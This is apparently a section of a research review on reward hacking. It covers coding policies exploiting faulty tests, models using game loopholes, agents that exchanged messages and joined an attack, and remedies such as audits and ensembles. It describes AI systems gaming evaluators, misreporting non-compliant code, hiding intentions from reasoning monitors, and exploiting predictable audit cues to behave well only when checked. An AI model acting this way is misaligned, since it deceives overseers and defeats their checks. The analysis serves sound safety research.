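Researchers can track what a policy learns about its evaluator by saving copies of the policy during training, questioning each copy and examining its internal activity. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this with a coding model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. The model could explain how its tests fell short of its task well before it began to exploit the gap often. If the knowledge led to the hacking, it would come first, but other explanations fit this order too. The evaluator in this study was a set of coded tests, and there is much less evidence about what policies learn about reward models.

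### A coding model trained on faulty tests

Beigi and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 3,200 programming-contest problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem and strengthens those that beat the group's average. The proxy reward was the share of tests in an incomplete set that a program passed. This set had three known weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests supplied the gold reward. The policy was given only the problem statements, not the tests or a list of their weaknesses.

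A program counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests. During training, the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Before hacks became dominant, more programs passed the proxy tests while only partly satisfying the gold tests. By the end, about 65% of programs were hacks.

Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities that together would let a policy exploit its tests knowingly:

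- judging whether a program solves the problem
- predicting whether the evaluator will accept it
- explaining how a program could pass the tests without solving the problem.

They measured these abilities in three ways. First, two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning that the policy wrote while solving problems and scored it from 0 to 5 for each ability. Second, they showed each saved copy of the policy a fixed set of problems with finished programs, asked it one question per ability, and had the same judges score its answers. Third, they looked for each ability in the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

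The abilities appeared in the same order in the answers and in the activations, each slightly earlier in the activations:

| Ability or behaviour | Step, from answers to questions | Step, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting the evaluator | 47 | 43 |
| Reasoning about gaps | 103 | 96 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 | |

For the answers, the step is the one at which a score passes 0.25. Sustained hacking begins when at least a quarter of programs are hacks in two evaluations in a row.

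About a third of the reasoning about gaps that the policy gave when asked directly was missing from what it wrote while working. A developer who monitored only the written reasoning would therefore have underestimated what the policy could explain.

### Predicting hacks before they are common

Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one measure, the fraction of a fixed set of hacks on which a saved copy scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions. This measure passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking, and later levelled off at around 0.77.

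The score also predicted hacking better than the current hack rate did alone. Among 200 saved copies from before sustained hacking began, they compared copies that were hacking at similar rates. The table gives the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low combined score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Between the other two bands | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

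One copy hardly hacked but had a high score, and it went on to hack more than a copy that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. The score could therefore be a useful warning, whatever causes the relationship.

This result is weaker as evidence of a cause. The score and the hack rate both rise during training, so among copies with similar hack rates, those with higher scores may simply come from later steps. Comparing copies at the same step and hack rate would help rule this out. Copies from the same run are also not independent.

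The policy's knowledge of gaps in the tests also did not clearly come before its first hacks. Beigi and colleagues give an example in which the policy was already writing a hack at step 40, more than 60 steps before it could usually explain such gaps. It apparently treated the hack as a legitimate solution at first. By step 80 it was unsure, and by step 140 it wrote that the program did not solve the problem but would still pass. A policy could learn to explain hacks partly by stumbling on them and earning reward for them. In that case, hacking would have produced the knowledge at first, and the knowledge might or might not have increased the hacking later.

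### What the questions could detect

For the first ability, judges give high marks to a clear verdict with reasons specific to the program, so a confident mistake can apparently score well. At step 40, after this ability had passed its threshold, the policy's reasoning still treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 it did so for only 14%, and for 74% it acknowledged that the program failed the task. Passing the threshold probably shows that the policy had begun to give definite verdicts, but the later shift is better evidence that it had learned the difference between passing the tests and solving the problem.

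The other two questions suggest part of the answer. One is whether "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness" would accept the program, and what it might miss. The other is how the program could pass while failing the task. A policy that had never considered its own tests could learn from these questions that an evaluator might be faulty, then find the trick by reading the program.

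The questions stayed the same throughout, so their wording cannot explain why the score rose. Training must have changed the policy, but it may have made the policy better at recognising a certain kind of program without giving it any belief about the tests that were scoring it.

The AI judges add some uncertainty, though perhaps less than expected. The two judges agreed on 94% of labels after the researchers reduced them to high or low, and people who checked 600 examples agreed with the judges on 92%. This agreement supports the judges' reading of what the policy wrote, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses the same information when it writes programs.

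### Changing the reward partway through

Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the policy at about step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40 and the combined score was 0.74, and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the policy about the change.

Three of the new rewards each fixed two of the three weaknesses in the tests. In each case the policy moved to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks after 60 steps. The policy's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. So what the policy had learned was not tied to one memorised exploit.

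With the gold reward, the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the original faulty tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Training on a correct reward had greatly reduced the hacking without removing the policy's ability to explain it, so a low hack rate does not prove that a policy has forgotten its exploits.

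The steady score also shows a limit of the questions. It hardly changed under the gold reward, even though the policy's real evaluator no longer accepted those hacks. It also hardly changed when Beigi and colleagues fixed all three weaknesses in the proxy tests, ending at 0.73. If it tracked the policy's beliefs about its current evaluator, it should have fallen both times. It seems instead to measure whether the policy understands how such programs could fool some faulty evaluator. This understanding is still relevant to gaming, but it is more general than knowledge of the evaluator in use.

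The changes in behaviour don't establish gaming either, because they came from further training, which also changes habits. The experiments gave the policy no new information about its evaluator.

Even the rapid return of hacking has a partial explanation that involves no knowledge of the evaluator. The policy still hacked occasionally, so it had a head start. If each training step raises the log-odds of hacking, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount, going from a hack rate of 3% to 25% would take less than a third as many steps as going from 0.01% to 25%. How much of the difference in speed this explains depends on how rare hacks were when training first began and how steadily training strengthens them.

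With random rewards, by contrast, the combined score fell over 70 steps from 0.74 to about 0.15, the level of an honest baseline, and the share of hack-like programs fell to between 4% and 7%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that any consistent reward preserves the ability, while an inconsistent one lets it decay. However, random updates may also have degraded much else the policy had learned, so the decay may not be specific to knowledge of evaluators.

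### Removing directions from the activations

A more direct test of whether the knowledge causes hacking is to interfere with it and see whether hacking changes. For each ability, Beigi and colleagues recorded the policy's activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer. They averaged the activations for questions where the answer later scored 4 or 5, and subtracted the average for those where it scored 0 or 1. This gave them a direction in activation space, and they used the size of an activation along it as a measure of the ability. These measures separated high-scoring from low-scoring cases well, and still worked on types of exploit that the researchers had not used to find the directions.

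They then removed the component along all three directions while the policy solved problems. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, directions from shuffled labels, or a direction associated with successful coding. Accuracy in a coding test without the evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing the direction for successful coding lowered it to 0.44. Adding the three directions increased hacking.

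This is the strongest evidence in the study that something the questions detect also affects what the policy does. General damage to the policy's coding ability would not easily explain the result. But the removal also led to more ordinary failures and fewer programs that passed the proxy tests honestly while only partly satisfying the gold tests. Beigi and colleagues therefore see the removal as evidence about causes, not a clean way to prevent hacking.

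It is unclear what the directions represent. Many of the high scores for explaining gaps must come from programs that contain a trick, so the corresponding direction may partly represent whether a program contains a trick. Removing it could make the policy less likely to write such a program even if the policy had no representation of an evaluator. The scores remained readable on programs that were not hacks, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. In terms of the three places where knowledge can sit, the experiment shows that the information is inside the policy, but not whether the policy stores it as facts about an evaluator or as part of a habit.

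Results from other models also suggest that the ability to explain a gap is partly separate from the tendency to exploit it. After the same training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 0.08, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model. This may be because hacking requires understanding the gap, or because the small model is bad at both. But the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a combined score of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the untuned version, while its hack rate was only 0.48, within the range of the untuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress hacking without removing that understanding.

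They also gave the saved copies questions unrelated to coding that other researchers use to detect broader misalignment. The combined score explained 77% of the variation in misaligned answers and started rising about 45 steps before they did. Since both rise during training, this is again a correlation with a time lag. The researchers describe it as support for a warning signal, not a complete causal account.

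### Policies trained against AI judges

These results don't show that a policy learns comparable things about a learned evaluator. A coded test accepts or rejects a program by fixed rules that a good programmer could guess, whereas the scores from a reward model or an AI judge may depend on features that nobody, including the developers, has written down.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with biases planted in AI judges. Each judge favoured a certain kind of wording, format or tone, or answers that praised themselves. The experiment covered eight combinations of bias and subject area. In six, policies began to exploit the bias at a recognisable point, though that point varied a lot. The proxy reward then kept rising while a score without the bias fell or levelled off. The other two showed no hacking,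 perhaps because the policies rarely produced the favoured behaviour in those subjects, so training had little to reinforce.

If that explanation is right, it suggests that the policy acquired a habit rather than knowledge of the judge. Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally, whereas a policy that knew what the judge scored highly could produce it deliberately, however rare it had been before. But the explanation is a hypothesis, and the same delay could occur if the policy needed a few chance successes before it could infer what the judge scored highly.

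In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy earned reward when an AI evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about its solutions. The policy's accuracy on reasoning problems improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the policy was writing solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes" even when the solutions were wrong, apparently by exploiting the evaluator's general tendency to agree. As with the invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found, the outputs alone don't show whether the policy represents the evaluator as having this weakness.

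### Biases taught from documents

To test whether knowing facts about an evaluator can cause a model to exploit it, a researcher could supply those facts separately from the rewards. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used a design like this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first trained a language model on documents describing the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and held out the rest.

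The held-out biases matter most here because the model was never rewarded for exploiting them, so exploiting one could not be a reward-trained habit specific to that bias. A model that had stored the contents of the documents and learned to act on them could exploit a held-out bias straight away. This makes the design the closest available test of whether knowledge of a learned reward causes exploitation. The key comparison is how often the model exploits held-out biases relative to a model that went through the same second stage but had never read about them.

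That comparison is necessary because habits can spread to new situations too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that training on mathematics questions taught several models a shortcut, choosing option A. They then chose A more often on general-knowledge questions absent from their training, where the original models tended to avoid it. In one test, moving the same harmful text from one position to another changed how often a model selected it by about 84 percentage points. The learned preference for a position transferred without the models needing to know anything about who would score the new questions.

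Habit is a weaker explanation for the held-out biases if they have little in common with the ones used in training. A habit of choosing A applies to every question that has an option A, but a habit of adding lists would not make a model also mention the weather. The less similar the biases are, the more we have to explain the model's behavior by what it read.

Reading about the evaluator introduces another confound, because the model may be imitating the documents rather than exploiting the evaluator. A document that describes what reward models score highly will often also describe AI systems producing it, and language models tend to imitate the kind of text they have read. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model that read the documents but skipped the second stage, or documents that described a bias without describing any model that acted on it. They could also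 change the model's information about the evaluator and see whether the behavior stopped.

Beliefs taught by documents may also affect behaviour less than their designers expect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether such documents could protect a model from the wider misalignment that can follow from learning to hack rewards. About 56,000 synthetic documents presented reward hacking to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find faults in their tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier used a similar framing in prompts. The documents did not protect the model. Training a model on many documents about a claim therefore does not ensure that the claim will guide what it does. A failure to exploit held-out biases would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have lacked a motive or might have absorbed the facts only superficially.

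### Planted loopholes in games

Another approach is to look for intent in existing models, without training them on a faulty reward. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added loopholes to text-based games and gave models access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, a model could find a file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's private instructions, or insert text into what its opponent saw. The software recorded these exploits automatically, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether a hack had occurred.

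Across 12 models and 21 games, models used a loophole in an average of 17.2% of trajectories, each made up of three games in a row with memory carried over. Averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. In a separate experiment with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking, and telling models not to hack reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think much of this was deliberate. First, some models wrote that they had found a cheat and would use it. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a trick because it would break the rules of the game, then kept looking for where the game stored the answer. Second, the behavior recurred more reliably than an accident usually would. In ten-game trajectories of a word-guessing game, three models sometimes took several games to discover the loophole, but after first using it they almost always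 did so again.

The repetition is good evidence that the behavior wasn't accidental, but weaker evidence that the models intended to cheat. A model that remembers where a useful file is will return to it whether or not it regards the file as forbidden. Language models also tend to continue patterns from earlier in their context. The instructions added to the ambiguity because they allowed models to use the file system without using up a turn, but didn't specify which files were off limits.

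Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the solution file. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time in the easiest version, which told them where it was, and never in the harder versions. The models may have been willing to cheat only when it took no effort, or they may have taken the hint as permission. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always determine intent, since a model may open a file out of curiosity and a weak model may trigger a bug by mistake.

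Telling the models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that another model would replace them if they lost, made little difference to how often they hacked. Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. One might expect pressure to have a larger effect if the models were pursuing reward for its own sake, but they may not have believed threats that appeared only in a prompt.

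These experiments show models using information they had found about how a game worked, with no training in between. In that respect, they come closer to gaming than Beigi and colleagues' reward switches do. But the information was about files and bugs in a coded game, and most of the evidence about what the models took the rules to be comes from their written reasons.

### When the agent has misunderstood

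A model can appear to cheat, or to behave well, because it has misread its situation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports several examples in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. In some of these maps, a visible reward is the proxy and a hidden one measures what the designers wanted.

One map tests whether an agent will accept being shut down. It contains a tile that may interrupt the agent, and a safe agent should neither avoid the tile nor disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden reward of 41.27, close to the estimated maximum, and a visible reward of −1.64. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, was interrupted, and concluded that it must have picked the object up. Judged only by its rewards, it looked like an agent that put safety ahead of its visible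 reward.

A different map requires the agent to reach a goal without entering water. After reinforcement learning, small models often headed straight for the water. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models had mistaken the water for the goal, probably because both end the game. Training then reinforced the mistake, because each step deducts one point and a quick end lost fewer points than wandering. This could look like a learned trick for saving points, but the visible and hidden rewards are identical on this map, so there was no gap between them to exploit. The policy's score also remained poor. Models with 7 billion parameters failed in the same way, while one of the runs with 14 billion found the real goal.

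The boat-race map is a more ambiguous case. The agent should travel round a circuit and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth across one arrow, noticed in its reasoning that it was repeating itself, and continued. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as an exploit, but the prompts did not tell the model its objective or how the reward worked. If the model was trying to exploit the proxy, it had little success, since its visible reward averaged only 9.43, less than its hidden reward of 12.66.

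Their check suggests that confusion explains part of the behaviour on this map. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without being told, so they conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem. But the instruction closed over half the gap between the two models, which may differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that reward hacking caused the rest of the gap.

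Reinforcement learning separated the visible and hidden rewards more clearly. On the boat race, policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, while untrained versions of the same models did badly on both. The policies found the back-and-forth movement early, and training reinforced it before they had ever completed a lap. Proxy divergence is therefore enough to explain the results. They are also consistent with a policy that has learned how the reward works, but they don't require one.

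Çağatan and Zhao ran a small test of whether behaviour depends on the evaluator, using a map where a shortcut crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. An agent that understood this and wanted the highest score would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. The four models they tested without training had higher visible reward than hidden reward, as they would with gaming, but they preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. They may have been unable to adjust, since the prompt never explained the supervisor.

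### Agents with a false belief about their scorer

Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 gave more direct signs of reasoning about their evaluator. The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand the scorer, more than to steal answers. Greenblatt's summary (2026) likewise gives this as the most common reason in the agents' own reasoning. They already had a general way of producing the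 expected answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without further effort. Training on this scorer's rewards alone would not have taught the agents to allow for a check it didn't make, so their false belief is better evidence that they acted on a model of an evaluator than a successful cheat would have been. The agents could still have brought habits from earlier training with stricter scorers, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also relied on the agents' written reasoning and used AI tools, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

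### Evaluators, evidence and confounds

| Study | Type of evaluator | Evidence of knowledge | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Coded tests | Answers to questions, activations, and less hacking after removing directions | The questions mention a faulty evaluator, and the score may reflect skill at recognising tricks |
| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | AI judges with planted biases | Outputs that suit the biases | Reinforcement of behaviour found by chance |
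| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | AI evaluator | Outputs that make the evaluator accept wrong answers | Habits that happen to suit the evaluator |
| Marks and colleagues | Learned reward, with biases described in documents | The documents supply the facts, and held-out biases test their use | A general habit of exploiting biases, or imitation of the documents |
| Roth and colleagues | Coded games | Written reasoning and repeated use of a loophole | Unclear permissions, curiosity and continuation of earlier actions |
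| Çağatan and Zhao | Coded gridworld rewards | Little, beyond the models' written reasoning | Misreading the map or not knowing the task |
| METR | Coded scorer that agents believed also read transcripts | Plans built around a false belief about the scorer | Habits from earlier training, and reliance on written reasoning |

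## Which remedies act on which mechanism

If proxy divergence and gaming differ in practice, some remedies should work better against one than the other. Most remedies test this poorly because they reduce the evaluator's errors, which both mechanisms depend on. For example, suppose one policy pads its answers out of habit and another does so to score well with a grader. If developers stop the reward model from overrating long answers, neither policy is rewarded for padding, and further training will probably shorten the answers of both. A more informative remedy would leave the errors in place and change only the information available to the policy about its evaluator.

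### Ensembles and uncertainty discounts

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models. Developers score each answer with the group's average score or, more cautiously, its lowest score. If one model overrates an answer by accident, the others probably won't.

How much this helps depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of k models has an error with variance v, and that any two errors have correlation c. The average score then has an error variance of

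v × (c + (1 − c)/k).

If true quality and each model's error have variance 1, differences in quality account for half the variation in a single model's scores. Averaging four models with independent errors raises that share to 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models raises it to only 62%, and no number of models can raise it above 67%.

Averaging is also weak against rare, very large errors. If independent errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, the average of four exceeds x with probability about 1/(16x³), because a single error of 4x is enough. The minimum exceeds x with probability 1/x¹², because all four errors must exceed x. Neither method removes an error that all the models share.

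Equally accurate reward models can differ a lot in what they overrate. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against two such models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Policies trained against the Qwen model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama model fabricated much less, but they failed to answer 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

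An ensemble could in principle cancel errors that differ like this. But both reward models gave roughly the same score to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that didn't, and an ensemble would keep that error. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of the scores from two reward models of different families. AI judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the policy trained on one reward model with no remedy.

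An uncertainty discount lowers the reward where several estimates disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies one when there is wide variation among several estimates of an action's total future reward or among several simulated human ratings. In gridworlds and simulated robots, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine standard methods.

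The method assumes that the proxy is most wrong where the uncertainty is greatest, which may not be true. All the estimates are trained on the same proxy reward, so with enough experience they should all become high for an exploit that yields a high proxy reward. Repeating the exploit could therefore remove the disagreement that would have discouraged it, unless the human ratings still varied.

### A trained auditor

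Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared an ensemble with a more active defence. They trained one model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught, and another, the Auditor, to catch it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The researchers then trained a new policy on the reward

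proxy score × A^γ,

where γ sets how severely suspicion reduces the score. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length in tokens | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| No remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
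| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble removed 61% of the length that training had added, 53% of the sycophancy and 31% of the gaming of code tests. The code exploits may simply be harder to remove, since the KL penalty and the Auditor were also least effective against them. The ensemble's result is therefore not clear evidence that these exploits depend more on knowledge of the evaluator, which averaging doesn't affect.

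The Auditor penalises suspicious answers regardless of why the policy wrote them, so its success doesn't identify the mechanism either. The researchers also froze the Auditor before training the final policy, which made the combined score a new fixed proxy, and a policy optimised harder against it might have exploited errors in it too.

### Penalising changes in what the policy does

A KL penalty limits changes in the policy's action probabilities, and Kwa and colleagues showed that it can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, instead penalizes changes in occupancy, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The difference matters in tasks with many steps, where a small change in action probabilities can greatly change occupancy. A robot that changes one decision at a doorway can spend the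 rest of the day in a different room, even if it then acts as the original policy would have acted there.

The chi-squared distance is a useful way to measure such a change. For each state and action, let w be the new policy's visit frequency divided by the starting policy's. The distance is the average of (w − 1)² over the starting policy's visits. If proxy and goal both have variance 1 over those visits and a positive correlation of r, then

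gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared distance)) / r.

This follows from splitting the proxy into r times the goal plus a remainder uncorrelated with the goal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit frequencies can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared distance). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the goal. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 at a distance of 1 guarantees a goal gain of at least 0.40. At a distance of 4, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any improvement in the goal.

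The chi-squared penalty would also block the exploit that defeats a KL penalty. In the earlier example with power-law errors, moving 2.1% of the probability to outputs with errors above 1,000 produced a KL divergence of at most 0.35 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 440,000.

The bound holds whatever information the policy has about its evaluator, so it covers both mechanisms. The penalty is most effective against exploits that were rare in the starting policy. It does little against those that were already common, such as flattery, although a measured value of r should then reflect them. Early stopping also limits both kinds of exploitation, but it stops useful learning too.

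### Why some outside information is necessary

To use this bound, developers need to know r, which means measuring true quality on some of the starting policy's outputs. Moya and colleagues showed that developers can't tell from a coded test's results which accepted answers are wrong. They also proved that no remedy based on those results alone can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. Suppose the test accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only one kind is correct. Such a remedy must make the same update whichever kind is correct. If the update makes A less common, it removes errors when A is wrong and correct answers when A is right. A penalty based only on the policy and the test's results has the same problem.

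Audits can supply information that a reward signal lacks. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The test checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to copy the hint, so the test accepted 99.4% of its answers although only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

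The correction uses the audits to make wrong answers less likely. It leaves out any part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so for a small update, a fall in accepted errors means an equal rise in correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the answers was probably enough here because nearly all the errors came from one flaw. Correcting rarer or more varied errors might take many more audits.

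### Frequent, rare and targeted audits

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of auditing a policy trained against a learned reward model. They define rent as the proxy reward minus the gold reward. An unaudited output earns its proxy reward. An audited output earns its gold reward, minus a fine of F for each unit of rent above a tolerance. If each output has a probability p of being audited, its average reward is

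proxy reward − p × rent − p × F × (rent above the tolerance).

They kept p × F at 1 and varied the balance between frequent audits and severe fines. The win rate below is how often AI judges preferred the final policy's answers to the starting policy's:

| Audits | Share of outputs | Fine F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, gold reward without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
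| Random | 5% | 20 | About 70.8% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted at disagreement between two reward models | 5% planned, 8.2% actual | 20 | 73.1% |

Economic theory predicts that a rational offender will respond equally to any audits with the same expected fine. Here frequent, mild audits worked better, though most of the improvement came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training noise. When fines are rare and severe, a few fined outputs dominate the updates that include them.

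That explanation doesn't require the policy to know that audits exist. Nobody told it the audit rate or the fine, and the audits gave it a more accurate reward on average. These audits would work at least as well against proxy divergence as against gaming, even though the term "deterrence" suggests a remedy for gaming.

The targeted audits, which used disagreement between reward models to choose which outputs to check, had the highest win rate in the table. Using the lower of two models' scores as the reward, another way to use disagreement, did worse than no remedy. However, the targeted audits also added gold rewards, which taking the lower score does not.

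A fixed threshold can encourage evasion. Taxpayers sometimes report incomes just below a threshold where the rules change, which economists call bunching. Wang and colleagues looked for bunching just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit and found 3.7% more outputs than expected. Random audits, which have no threshold, produced an excess of 0.1%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the effect may not be real. Even a clear effect would not establish gaming, because training reinforces outputs that happen to fall just below the threshold and penalises those just above it.

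### When the policy can predict the check

The predictability of checks matters more when an agent can act on it. Random checks deter an agent that maximises its own payoff only if it can't learn about them before it acts, according to *Blindfold* (2026), which attributes the result to Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026).

Suppose an exploit is worth 1 point, the penalty for getting caught is 20 points, and the evaluator checks 10% of outputs at random. The expected penalty is 2 points, so exploiting lowers the agent's expected score. But suppose a cue appears in the prompt for 80% of the checked outputs and none of the unchecked ones. When the cue is absent, the chance of a check is only about 2%, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.43 points. The agent can behave well when it sees the cue and exploit the evaluator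 the other 92% of the time.

Hiding the sign of an audit is the closest to a remedy for gaming alone, because it changes the information available to the agent without correcting the evaluator's errors. But a policy with no concept of an audit could also benefit from the sign. If enough training prompts contained it, the updates could make the policy respond differently when the sign is present.

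The choice of what to check can also leak information. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report which factors influenced their answers, when an evaluator can check only some of those factors. The paper simulates an agent that works out the best report under each rule for choosing what to check. The agent left out 36.9% of the factors when the chance of a check was proportional to what the report claimed, but reported all of them truthfully when the checks didn't depend on the report. Making 10% of the checks independent of the report restored about 98% of the truthful reporting. Real language models adapted much less without a table of rewards, which suggests that giving them the rule mattered.

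*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* argues that hiding whether a task is real or a test can lead a misaligned agent to reveal itself during a test and to behave well on real tasks in case they are tests. The second effect disappears whenever the agent can tell that nobody is checking.

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that training can't rule out a policy that behaves well only when someone might observe it. Training can only reward or penalise what the evaluator observes, so this policy produces the same data as one that always behaves well. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents mostly act without oversight and may take steps to avoid it. This is a strong argument about what training data can reveal, but it doesn't show which policy training will produce, because a simple habit of following the rule would fit the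 same data.

Some checks may therefore reduce proxy divergence while encouraging gaming. Wang and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning taught it to hide its intentions. Checks that rely on an agent's own account have a similar weakness. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, the agents described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22% of their reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33% of their solutions. The paper suggests hidden tests based on the task's specification as an independent check, but warns that developers should measure how well these tests work.

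### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

Another remedy aims to limit the harm that hacking causes. According to Beigi and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model that learns to exploit a proxy in one area can develop more strategic misbehaviour, such as appearing compliant when monitored but pursuing other aims when unobserved. Beigi and colleagues saw a milder spread in a Hacker they trained only to game code tests, which became 22.5% more sycophantic without being rewarded for sycophancy.

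Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The reasoning is that rewarding a hack the model believes is forbidden also rewards breaking the rules, and rule-breaking may then spread to other tasks. If the prompt permits the hack, the model can exploit the test and still follow its instructions.

Permission to hack doesn't change the evaluator or the rewards, so there is no reason to expect hacking itself to fall. A previously reluctant model might even hack sooner. The remedy therefore reduces neither proxy divergence nor gaming, and a developer who needs working code would still have to fix the tests.

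If giving a model permission to hack reduces its wider misbehaviour, that would suggest that the model's understanding of a hack affects what it learns from the reward. But the permission might only tie the misbehaviour to a certain kind of prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment behind such triggers. Tests of this remedy therefore need both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training prompts. The form of the permission may also matter, since the documents in *Shallow Beliefs* that described hacking as acceptable gave no protection.

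### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, fit a new reward model to them, and continue training. This gives the reward model data on the kinds of answers the policy now writes, which should reduce extremal failure.

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold reward. The total is

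d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

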